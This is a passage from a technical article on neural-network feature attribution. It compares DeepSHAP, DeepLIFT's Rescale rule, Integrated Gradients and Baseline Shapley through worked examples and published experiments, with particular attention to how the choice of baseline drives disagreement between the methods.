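Averaging also increases computation, because each baseline needs its own backward pass. Chen, Lundberg and Lee used 1,000 random training images as baselines for a classifier of small colour photographs, and 100 examples for handwritten digits and for credit applications. With random sampling, using 1,000 baselines instead of 100 takes ten times as long and reduces the sampling error to about a third. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision models through concepts, presents DeepLIFT as an alternative to Integrated Gradients that needs less computation. This is true for one baseline,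 but DeepSHAP with 100 baselines takes about as many backward passes as Integrated Gradients with 100 steps.

### Why the total survives every layer

DeepSHAP keeps completeness exactly, whatever its errors in dividing the credit. The proof works backwards by induction. At the last layer, the attributions add up to the change in output because the rule for that layer satisfies completeness. Now suppose that the attributions aⱼ of the units in some layer have the right total. Unit j owes its own change Δhⱼ to the units before it, and input i to that unit accounts for φᵢ(hⱼ) of the change. DeepSHAP gives input i

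$$a_i = \sum_j \frac{\phi_i(h_j)}{\Delta h_j}\,a_j$$

The rule for unit j also satisfies completeness, so the fractions for each j add up to 1. The total passes to the earlier layer unchanged, and the same step repeats until it reaches the input features. A unit that doesn't change would cause a division by zero, so Chen, Lundberg and Lee set its fractions to 0, which loses nothing because the unit has no credit to pass on.

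Any model can take the place of a neural network layer in this argument, as long as some attribution method can explain it. The attributions must sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

### Pipelines and speed

Chen, Lundberg and Lee use this freedom to explain chains of different models. In one experiment on home-equity loan data, they used an ensemble of decision trees to simulate a fraud score and a neural network to simulate a credit score. Both scores went into a bank's model, another tree ensemble, which predicted whether an applicant was a good risk. Explaining the bank's model alone shows that the two scores matter, which is of little use to an applicant. DeepSHAP attributes each score's contribution to the data used to compute it, such as how recently the applicant missed a payment.

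With DeepSHAP, the companies don't have to show each other their models. The bank sends each score's attribution to the company that produced the score, and the company sends back attributions for the original features. They only need to agree on the baselines. A sampling method would need access to the whole chain of models.

On this chain, DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, two methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling. Replacing the five features that DeepSHAP ranked highest or lowest changed the prediction about as much as replacing those ranked by the best sampling methods. In another test, a neural network extracted features from images of handwritten digits, and a tree ensemble used them to classify each digit as zero or nonzero. DeepSHAP was again faster, and it performed about as well as IME and better than KernelSHAP. With a fixed background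 set, DeepSHAP also produces the same attributions on every run, while sampling estimates vary.

The same scheme can explain a model's error on each example as well as its output. Chen, Lundberg and Lee gave a mortality prediction model data in which body weight was recorded in pounds instead of kilograms for some of the later survey years. For people who had died, the error attributions showed that weight was causing false predictions. The fault was not clearly visible for survivors, because the inflated weights made the model more confident in the correct answer.

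A decision tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so ordinary Integrated Gradients can't explain a pipeline that contains trees. Chen, Lundberg and Lee mention an extension, Generalized Integrated Gradients, that covers mixed pipelines and errors, though they object that integrating along a path can be slow or imprecise. They also note that Integrated Gradients could itself explain the neural network in a DeepSHAP pipeline. Pipelines are therefore a good argument for passing credit backwards from model to model, but a weaker one for using the Rescale rule inside the network. They give no reason to prefer DeepSHAP for a single image classifier.

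### How good is the Shapley estimate?

Chen, Covert and colleagues attribute DeepSHAP's bias to the approximate rules within each layer and the chain rule that joins the layers. The chain rule causes errors even if every component gets its exact Shapley value. In the earlier example of x₁x₂x₃, DeepSHAP divides credit correctly at both multiplications but doesn't give each feature its Shapley value of ⅓.

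Networks designed to compute Shapley values have the same limit. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) describes networks in which each module takes only a few inputs, usually two to four, so that it can compute its own Shapley values exactly. The explanation of the whole network is also exact if there is a single layer of modules. For several layers, the paper proves only that the attributions add up to the correct total and that absent features receive zero attribution.

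The size of the error is an empirical matter. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, compared several methods with Shapley values on three networks, using zero as the baseline:

| Network's task | Features | Source of the reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | Exact, with 262,144 runs for each of 100 cases |
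| Patterns in DNA | 200 | About 800,000 sampling iterations for each of 50 sequences |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | Sampling on 50 images, about four hours in total |

Ancona and colleagues measured the average size of the errors and how well each method ranked the features. They left out DeepSHAP because with a fixed zero baseline it equals DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, which they did test. The paper plots the errors without giving numbers, but the order is clear. Their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), came closer to the Shapley values than both DeepLIFT rules and Integrated Gradients on all three tasks. On the DNA task, the best backpropagation method was the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel that Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended. Ancona and colleagues describe the backpropagation methods as fast but coarse approximations.

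This is the most direct evidence on how well DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values, and it is unfavorable. However, the networks were small, and a test with one baseline can't show whether averaging over a background set reduces the errors. Distance from the Shapley value is a fault in DeepSHAP, which is meant to approximate that value, but not necessarily in Integrated Gradients, which is designed to compute a different quantity.

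DASP is more accurate because it follows whole groups of features through the network. For each group size, it describes the effect of a randomly chosen group on the first layer by a mean and a variance. It then passes both through the later layers and compares the output with and without the feature being scored. Trying every group size takes about d² evaluations for d features, or about 615,000 for a 784-pixel image of a digit, though a few sizes were enough in the experiments. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that DASP is also biased, because it treats the inputs to each inner unit as independent when they aren't. They add that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP support more kinds of layers.

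Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend DeepSHAP for finding faults in models and for suggesting scientific ideas that researchers will then investigate, especially when the model or the input is very large. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest letting a method with stronger guarantees run to completion, or using a model that people can understand directly.

### Operations without a rule

DeepSHAP needs a rule for every operation in the network, while Integrated Gradients needs only the gradient of the whole network. Lundberg and Lee list three kinds of components whose Shapley values are easy to compute: linear operations, max pooling, and activation functions with one input. These cover a simple image classifier. Shrikumar and colleagues left recurrent networks as an open question.

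For operations that lacked a multiplier, DeepLIFT's public code kept the ordinary gradient, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). This can go badly wrong with products. Take the product ab at a = 2 and b = 3, with a baseline of zero. The output changes by 6. The gradient is 3 for a and 2 for b, so multiplying by the changes gives each of them 6, for a total of 12. The Shapley value gives each of them 3. A correct rule is easy to derive by averaging the two orders in which a and b can change from their baseline values a′ and b′:

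$$m_a = \frac{b+b'}{2}, \qquad m_b = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, contain many such operations. Their attention layers multiply numbers that both depend on the input, and compute some of those numbers with a softmax, where every output depends on every input. Their normalisation layers divide each unit by a measure of spread across many units. Anyone applying DeepSHAP to a transformer should therefore check which rule the software uses for each of these operations.

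A simple check is to add up the attributions and compare the total with f(x) minus the average output over the background set. In the product example, a total of 12 instead of 6 would reveal the error. But attributions can have the correct total and still be misleading. The Rescale rule passed this check for min(x₁, x₂) while giving one feature nothing, and the two networks for x₁x₂x₃ would pass it with different attributions. A wrong total from Integrated Gradients usually means it needs more steps, while one from DeepSHAP points to an operation with the wrong rule, which more baselines won't fix.

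### Which algorithm did a paper use?

Published results for "SHAP" on a neural network may come from any of several algorithms, some of which don't use DeepLIFT. Even in the paper that introduced DeepSHAP, Lundberg and Lee used KernelSHAP with 50,000 samples to compute the SHAP values they compared with DeepLIFT on handwritten digits. The good result in that experiment supports Shapley values in general, but it isn't evidence for DeepSHAP.

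The name "DeepSHAP" doesn't reliably identify the method a paper used. In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) use it for a method that draws a random baseline, picks a random point between it and a noisy copy of the input, and averages the gradients over many such draws. This method is Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients. Their results section lists a "gradient explainer", a "deep explainer" and a "kernel explainer" as separate variants of SHAP, so they may well have run the real DeepSHAP too. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) calls the combination of DeepLIFT and SHAP "DeepLift SHAP".

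If a comparison with Integrated Gradients used Expected Gradients under the name "DeepSHAP", it shows only the effect of changing the baselines. Chen, Covert and colleagues ask researchers to report how they removed features, which baselines they used and which algorithm estimated the Shapley values.

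## When the two must agree and when they can differ

DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients are very similar when they use the same single baseline. DeepSHAP then does no averaging over baselines, so in a network of weighted sums and ReLUs it is the same as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Both methods multiply the change in each feature by a kind of average slope, and both sets of attributions add up to the same total. With the same baseline, the Rescale rule gives exactly the same attributions as Integrated Gradients in certain networks but can give very different ones in others, although some researchers treat it as a fast way to compute Integrated Gradients.

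### One hidden layer

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Unit j takes a weighted sum of the features and applies an activation function σ, and the output is a weighted sum of the results:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(z_j), \qquad z_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i$$

As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline x′ to x, each zⱼ moves at a constant rate from its baseline value z′ⱼ to its final value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the unit's average slope along the way is

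$$\int_0^1 \sigma'(z'_j + \alpha\,\Delta z_j)\,d\alpha = \frac{\sigma(z_j)-\sigma(z'_j)}{\Delta z_j}$$

The right-hand side is the unit's change in output divided by its change in input, which is the Rescale ratio. Putting it into the formula for Integrated Gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta x_i \sum_j v_j\,w_{ji}\,\frac{\sigma(z_j)-\sigma(z'_j)}{\Delta z_j}$$

DeepLIFT computes the same expression in its backward pass, so the two methods agree exactly. If zⱼ doesn't change, its slope is the same everywhere on the line, and DeepLIFT uses that slope in place of the ratio. The proof holds for sigmoids as well as ReLUs. It also covers networks with direct connections from the features to the output, which is why both methods gave the same answer for the small network that computes min(x₁, x₂).

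For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1) with a baseline of zero, the input to the ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so DeepLIFT's Rescale ratio is 2/3. Multiplying it by the changes of 2 and 1 gives attributions of 4/3 and 2/3. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions, because the ReLU is off for the first third of the line from the baseline to the input and on for the rest, which makes the average slope 2/3. DeepLIFT computes these values exactly here, while the usual sum for Integrated Gradients with 20 steps gives 1.4 and 0.7, which is 5% too high.

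The exact Shapley values are different. If x₁ changes first, it raises the output by 1, and x₂ then adds another 1. If x₂ changes first, it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 2. Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders, giving 3/2 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂. So even with a single ReLU, DeepSHAP computes the Integrated Gradients attributions rather than the Shapley values it is meant to approximate.

The proof assumes a linear output. If the analyst explains a probability instead of a logit, the final sigmoid or softmax adds a second nonlinear step, and the two methods no longer have to agree.

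### Deep networks without biases

There is one kind of deep network in which the methods also agree. Suppose every layer consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, no unit has a bias (the constant bⱼ), and the baseline is zero. Because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any α ≥ 0, multiplying the input by α multiplies every unit in the network by α. A unit that is on at the real input is therefore on along the whole line, and a unit that is off stays off. The gradient is constant along the line, which leaves

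$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

DeepLIFT gives the same formula. Every unit's input is 0 at the baseline, so its Rescale ratio is ReLU(z)/z. This equals the ordinary slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues prove this result for DeepLIFT in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, using an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation.

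This agreement has limited practical use. In such a network, both methods reduce to multiplying the input by its gradient, so a single backward pass gives the same result. Most classifiers have biases, so agreement is not guaranteed for them. The baseline must also be zero after preprocessing. Image pipelines often subtract an average colour, which makes the values of a black picture nonzero.

Max pooling can make the methods differ even without biases. A maximum also scales with its inputs, so Integrated Gradients still equals the gradient times the input. For max(x₁, x₂) at (5, 4), Integrated Gradients attributes 5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, whereas Lundberg and Lee's rule for max pooling attributes 3 and 2. If the network instead computes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the Rescale rule gives 5 and 0, so whether DeepSHAP matches Integrated Gradients on this function depends on how the network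 computes it.

### What goes wrong with a second hidden layer

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues show that both methods add up contributions over all routes from a feature to the output. Each route multiplies the weights it passes through by the slopes of the activation functions on the way. For a route p with weights w and activation functions σₖ, the contributions are

$$\text{IG:}\quad \Delta x_i \prod_{p} w \int_0^1 \prod_{k \in p} \sigma_k'\big(z_k(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{Rescale:}\quad \Delta x_i \prod_{p} w \prod_{k \in p} \frac{\Delta \sigma_k}{\Delta z_k}$$

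Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes at each point of the line and then averages the products, while the Rescale rule finds one ratio per unit and multiplies these. This difference can affect the result only when a route contains two or more activation functions. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues accept that the chain rule fails for average slopes, but in their experiments DeepLIFT usually approximated Integrated Gradients well, especially for simple models. One shallow network that rated film reviews behaved so much like a linear model that every method they tested gave equivalent results. The approximation failed for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network whose gates multiply one unit by another.

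*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves that the Rescale rule equals Integrated Gradients at any single layer, and calls DeepLIFT a layerwise version of Integrated Gradients. On this view, DeepLIFT uses a new straight line at each layer, from the layer's baseline values to its actual values, while Integrated Gradients uses only one, from the baseline input to the actual input. The first hidden layer bends that line wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so the later layers receive a path with corners.

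The pair of equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used against DeepLIFT shows what a corner can do. The methods disagreed only on the second network:

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At (3, 1), the Rescale rule gave 2 and −1 instead of 1.5 and −0.5. Following g along the line from a baseline of zero shows why:

| Fraction of the way, α | ReLU(x₁ − 1) | ReLU(x₂) | Input to the last ReLU | Output |
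|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to the last ReLU falls to −1/3 and then climbs to 1. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the whole line, including the half where this ReLU is off, while the Rescale rule uses only the values at the two endpoints. In the other network, both inner ReLUs are on from the start, so the input to the last ReLU changes linearly and the methods agree.

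This suggests that DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients agree in a ReLU network whenever no unit before the last hidden layer switches on or off along the line from the baseline to the input. The earlier layers then act as one fixed linear function along that line, and the proof for a single hidden layer covers the rest. This condition covers both earlier cases and is easy to check, because Integrated Gradients already runs the network at points along the line. A large image classifier will rarely meet it, because it has so many units that some will almost certainly switch.

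With more than one feature, completeness doesn't limit how much the two methods can differ. At (12, 10) the output of g is still 1, but Integrated Gradients gives 6 and −5, while the Rescale rule gives 11 and −10. Both pairs sum to 1 because the differences on the two features cancel. With only one feature, completeness would force the methods to agree however many layers there were. The chain rule can fail when several units feed into one. It holds in a single chain of units because the intermediate changes cancel, so the inequality Sundararajan and colleagues use to illustrate its failure is actually an equality.

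### The product of three features

Sundararajan and Najmi similarly objected that DeepSHAP's attributions for the product x₁x₂x₃ depend on which two features the network multiplies first.

The same problem occurs in g, which contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, so it doesn't depend on multiplying two features. An ordinary image classifier also consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, which makes g a closer comparison than the product, which Sundararajan and Najmi offer as an analogy.

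A better defense of DeepSHAP is that an analyst usually has one trained network to explain and may care how it reaches its output. If the network combines x₁ and x₂ before bringing in x₃, perhaps the explanation should reflect this. But then DeepSHAP is describing the network's internal structure, and its users can't also justify it by the Shapley value, which depends only on the function. Chen, Lundberg and Lee don't make this argument for DeepSHAP, but they prove that it gives exact Shapley values when every model in a series is linear. Integrated Gradients gives the same values in that linear case.

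The product also shows that DeepSHAP can give a feature either more or less than its Shapley value. There are three ways to choose which pair of features to multiply first, and each feature gets ½ in one of them and ¼ in the other two. The average is ⅓, the Shapley value, but a single network uses only one of these orders, so its errors don't average out.

### Integrated Gradients and the exact Shapley value

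It may seem odd that Integrated Gradients gets the Shapley value right for a product when DeepSHAP doesn't. The explanation is a formula that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Suppose every feature other than i is present with probability α, independently of the others. Owen's formula computes the expected marginal contribution of i and then averages over all values of α from 0 to 1:

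$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{d-1-|S|}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]\,d\alpha$$

The integral of the two powers of α is |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!, which is the weight in the Shapley formula. So the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

At each α, Integrated Gradients moves every feature a fraction α of the way from its baseline value to its input value. The Shapley value instead sets each feature independently to its input value with probability α, and otherwise to its baseline value. The two methods give the same attributions if the function is multilinear, meaning linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, because its average output over these random choices then equals its output at the average input. Products of different features, and sums of such products, are multilinear.

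Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, compare Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients using a cube with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner. Baseline Shapley uses only the function's values at the corners, while Integrated Gradients uses only its gradients along the diagonal from the baseline to the input. Two functions can have the same values at every corner but different gradients along that diagonal, so the two methods need not agree.

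They also agree for additive functions, which are sums of separate curves, one for each feature. The curves can have any shape, and each feature's attribution is the change in its curve between the baseline and the input. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves both results for any baseline. Together, these results cover many statistical models, including regressions with curved main effects and interactions such as x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃.

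Hama and colleagues extend the list to products that apply the same function to every feature, such as cos x₁ cos x₂, and to sums of these products. The extension applies only if the functions are still the same after each feature's change is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For exp(x₁) exp(x₂) with a baseline of zero, the methods agree at (1, 1), where symmetry forces an equal split. At (2, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 12.7 to x₁ and 6.4 to x₂, while Baseline Shapley gives 11.9 and 7.2.

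### How each method divides an interaction

For smooth functions, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients differ only in how they divide interactions among features. A Taylor expansion around the baseline rewrites the function as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies powers of the features' changes. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) separates the terms that contain one feature from the interaction terms, which contain several. Both methods give a one-feature term entirely to its feature and divide an interaction term only among the features in it. The Shapley value divides it equally, whereas Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the powers.

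The function x₁x₂² is the simplest case in which this matters. At (3, 2), from a baseline of zero, the output is 12. Baseline Shapley gives 6 to each feature. Integrated Gradients gives a third to x₁ and two-thirds to x₂, or 4 and 8. The same rule accounts for the earlier results for (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1):

| Term | Value | Credit to x₁, Integrated Gradients | Credit to x₁, Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
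| x₁³ | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 5 | 7.5 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 216 | 180 | 170 |

Either split of x₁x₂² is defensible. An equal split suits the question of what removing a feature would do, as with x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. Splitting by powers is better for measuring how strongly the term responds to each feature, since a 1% rise in x₂ raises x₁x₂² about twice as much as a 1% rise in x₁.

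The rule also shows when the choice hardly matters. A second-order interaction contains each of its two features once, so both methods divide it equally. The first disagreement comes from third-order terms. For x₁x₂² with any baseline, the formulas that Feng and colleagues derive imply that the two methods' credits to x₁ differ by

$$\frac{\Delta x_1\,(\Delta x_2)^2}{6}$$

Halving both distances from the baseline cuts this gap to an eighth. So for smooth functions, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley should give similar attributions when the baseline is close to the input. The difference can grow quickly as the baseline moves farther away, for example to a black image.

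Deng and colleagues list the Rescale rule with the split by powers and DeepSHAP with the equal split, which would group DeepSHAP with the Shapley value. The DeepSHAP entry can be correct for a single unit if DeepSHAP treats the weighted sum and the activation function as one component and computes that component's exact Shapley values, which are 3/2 and 1/2 for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Chen, Lundberg and Lee's version uses the Rescale rule for neural networks and gives 4/3 and 2/3. Neither entry can hold in general across several layers, since x₁x₂x₃ is a counterexample for DeepSHAP and g is one for the Rescale rule.

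The expansion also fails at the kink in a ReLU, where the function has no Taylor series. Deng and colleagues suggest replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. This gives some insight into ReLU networks, but the two methods' closeness near the baseline doesn't carry over to a function with a kink between the baseline and the input.

### The minimum of two features

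The function min(x₁, x₂) has a kink where x₁ = x₂. At (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₂, the smaller feature. Baseline Shapley gives ½ to each feature because it averages over both orders of changing them, and in each order the first change adds nothing and the second adds 1.

The incorrect values of 2.5 and −1.5 that Sundararajan and Najmi print for this example come from a different game, in which an absent feature is left out of the minimum instead of being set to zero. In that game x₁ alone earns 5, x₂ alone earns 1, and the two together earn 1:

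| Game | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent feature set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absent feature left out | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The error matters because Sundararajan and Najmi interpret the incorrect values. They suggest that Baseline Shapley makes sense if one thinks of x₁ as trying to raise the minimum and x₂ as trying to lower it. With the correct values, neither feature lowers the minimum, and the two share the attribution equally because the output is above zero only when both features are.

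DeepSHAP could match either Integrated Gradients or Baseline Shapley, depending on which DeepLIFT rule it uses. In the one-ReLU network for the minimum, the Rescale rule matches Integrated Gradients and RevealCancel matches Baseline Shapley. According to *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), the DeepLIFT software, as of version 0.6.6, used RevealCancel by default in fully connected layers. With those settings, it was not a close approximation of Integrated Gradients.

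It would be tempting to rank the two methods by their distance from the Shapley value, but these examples don't support a ranking. All use a baseline of zero:

| Function and input | Integrated Gradients | DeepSHAP | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1) | 4/3, 2/3 | 4/3, 2/3 | 3/2, 1/2 |
| g at (3, 1) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| max(x₁, x₂) at (5, 4), by max pooling | 5, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |

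In the first row, both methods differ from the Shapley value by the same amount. Only Integrated Gradients matches it in the second row, and only DeepSHAP does in the third. A classifier with ReLUs, biases and max pooling contains all three situations, so one can't predict from theory alone which method will be closer to the Shapley value.

### How large are the differences in fitted networks?

Feng and colleagues measured the gap between Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley in ReLU networks trained on simulated data. They generated 10,000 examples from a known function with added random noise, drawing each feature at random between −1 and 2. They then computed both methods' attributions for 100 random inputs, using the midpoint of 0.5 as the baseline for every feature.

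The first function was additive, with five features contributing through different curves. The two methods must agree on the true function, but a fitted network only approximates it and may contain small interactions absent from the data. Feng and colleagues found differences between the methods but judged that they were not substantial. The differences were much smaller for one feature, which entered through 1/(1 + |x₄|), than for the three features where they were largest.

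The second function had eight features and several interactions:

$$x_1 + \dots + x_8 + x_1x_2 + 0.5\,x_3x_4^2 + 2\max(x_5,x_6) + 1.5\,|x_7+x_8|$$

Here the methods also differ on the true function, except for x₁ and x₂. Fitting a network introduced a difference for x₁ too. For the other features, the differences were not much larger in the fitted network than in the true function. Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are "not excessively big" and that the choice between the methods should depend on convenience. They prefer Baseline Shapley for tabular data because it also works for decision trees.

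The design of the experiment probably favoured agreement. No feature was more than 1.5 from its baseline value, so by the gap formula the two methods can disagree over 0.5x₃x₄² by at most about 0.28. The functions had few features, and most of their interactions involved only two. An image classifier takes thousands of pixels as input, and recognising an object depends on many of them together. Feng and colleagues also computed Baseline Shapley itself, not DeepSHAP's approximation to it. Their results are reassuring for a credit model with a handful of variables, but they don't show how far DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients diverge on photographs.

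## How much of the disagreement comes from the baseline

Analysts comparing DeepSHAP with Integrated Gradients typically run Integrated Gradients from a single black or all-zero input and DeepSHAP from a background set of training examples. The methods then differ in their baselines as well as in their rules for dividing credit, so their attributions explain the model's output relative to different baselines. If this accounts for most of the disagreement, giving both methods the same baselines should remove much of it.

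### One function, several baselines

The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1) is a useful test, because both methods give the same attributions for it from any given baseline. Only the baseline can change the answer:

| Baseline | Output to compare with | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, with attributions averaged | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
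| Their mean input, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ gets twice as much credit as x₂. With a baseline of (2, 0), x₁ already has its final value, so x₂ gets all the credit. Averaging the two results puts x₂ ahead. Someone who ran Integrated Gradients from zero and DeepSHAP with this background set would get opposite rankings and might blame the algorithms, although the difference comes entirely from the baselines.

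The last row uses the mean input as the baseline, as the 2017 version of DeepSHAP did. This baseline produces a tie, and the credits add up to 2 instead of 3/2 because the output at the mean input is 0, while the mean output is 1/2.

In the second row, x₁ gets zero attribution because it equals its baseline value, which is also why the black parts of the killer whale get no credit. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that constant baselines are generally prone to this bias.

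### Black baselines and dark objects

Chen, Lundberg and Lee looked for the bias in a network that sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as ships and horses. The network classified 75.56% of the test images correctly. They explained its predictions for three pictures of black objects (a plane, a horse and an ostrich), once with a single black image as the baseline and once with 1,000 random training images as baselines. They sorted the pixels into ten bands of brightness and added up the absolute attributions in each band.

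Dark pixels received little attribution with the black baseline, even though the pictures contained many of them, but they received a large share when the training images were the baselines. Chen, Lundberg and Lee found the same bias when they repeated the test with Integrated Gradients and with the sampling method IME. The baseline therefore caused the bias, and switching from Integrated Gradients to DeepSHAP would not have fixed it.

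Three pictures chosen because they contain black objects can't show how often the bias matters. Chen, Lundberg and Lee also judged by eye that the second set of maps was more sensible, and did not test whether the network relied on the dark pixels.

A larger test measured how much the baseline affects the scores of Integrated Gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and a score called DiffID. This score adds and removes pixels in order of attribution and rewards larger effects on the classifier's output. The comparison included Guided Integrated Gradients, which replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the network:

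| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Guided Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.156 | 0.254 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | 0.304 | 0.288 |

Changing the baseline nearly doubled the score of Integrated Gradients. The guided version did better than the original with the first two baselines and worse with the third, so a benchmark that tests only one baseline could rank the methods either way. Such tests also need a value to replace deleted pixels, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice can change the ranking too.

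### Older men compared with older men

Researchers can also choose the baseline to fit the question they want to answer. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a network on a US health survey to predict whether a person would die within fifteen years. They used DeepSHAP to explain its prediction for a 74-year-old man, at first with 1,000 random people from the training data as baselines. Age and sex dominated the explanation because the baselines included many women and younger people.

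Switching the baselines to 1,000 men over 60 removed the effect of sex, because every baseline then had the same sex as the person whose prediction was being explained. Age mattered less. Physical activity mattered much more, because older men are less active than the general population, so an active man stands out among them. The network and its prediction were the same in both explanations.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest choosing such groups by clustering the training data on meaningful features that people can't change, such as age and sex. They tested this on 1,137 men aged 62 to 75 by replacing the highest-ranked features with the group's average values. Baselines from the same group identified the influential features substantially better than baselines from the general population. That isn't surprising, since the test also compares these men with other older men. It confirms that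 the attributions explain the model's predictions relative to that group, but it can't show that the group is the right baseline.

Integrated Gradients would also give sex no credit in this example if every baseline were male, so the result doesn't depend on how DeepSHAP passes credit backwards.

### A direct test with matched baselines

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, ran both methods with the same baselines. Their network takes a map of one year's surface temperatures, with 10,512 pixels, and estimates the global average temperature that results from influences such as greenhouse gases, leaving out natural fluctuations. For a simulated map of 2022, it estimated 15.4 °C. They explained this estimate with four baselines:

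| Baseline | Network's output | Total to divide | Where the attribution was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average map for 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Mid-latitude land and oceans, including the Himalayas |
| Map for 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average map for 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, North Pacific and Southern Ocean |

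Mamalakis and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP gave "almost identical results" for every baseline, while the maps for different baselines looked very different. The Himalayas were among the most important regions with the nineteenth-century baseline but not with the zero baseline. Many tropical regions showed the opposite pattern. The paper warns that anyone who compared one method's zero-baseline map with the other's nineteenth-century map would wrongly conclude that the methods disagreed, when the two maps were made to answer different questions.

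In this experiment, practically all of the disagreement came from the baseline. However, the network had only two hidden layers, with eight and five units. As the previous section showed, the methods agree in such a ReLU network if no unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off between the baseline and the input, and with eight units there are few chances for a switch. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that the methods agree because the network is simple and the task is nearly linear.

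### Simulations with known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested more methods on many more networks. They sorted the methods into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the attributions measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain gradients | Sensitivity to small changes |
| 2 | Gradient times input | Effect relative to a fixed reference, often zero |
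| 3 | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Effect relative to one chosen baseline |
| 4 | DeepSHAP, Expected Gradients | Effect relative to a background set |

The study used simulated data in which the outcome was the sum of separate effects of 12 features plus random noise, so each feature's true contribution was known in every case. Networks trained on continuous features had layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and those trained on categorical features were smaller. The study measured the correlation between each feature's attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test cases, and repeated every setting 200 times.

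When the baseline was each feature's average, the methods in group 3 performed almost as well as those in group 4, and both correlated strongly with the true effects. With a zero baseline, the results were worse and less stable when the data were not centred on zero, especially for nonlinear effects. In a further test with weak, medium and strong effects, the background-set methods were generally more accurate for the weak and medium ones.

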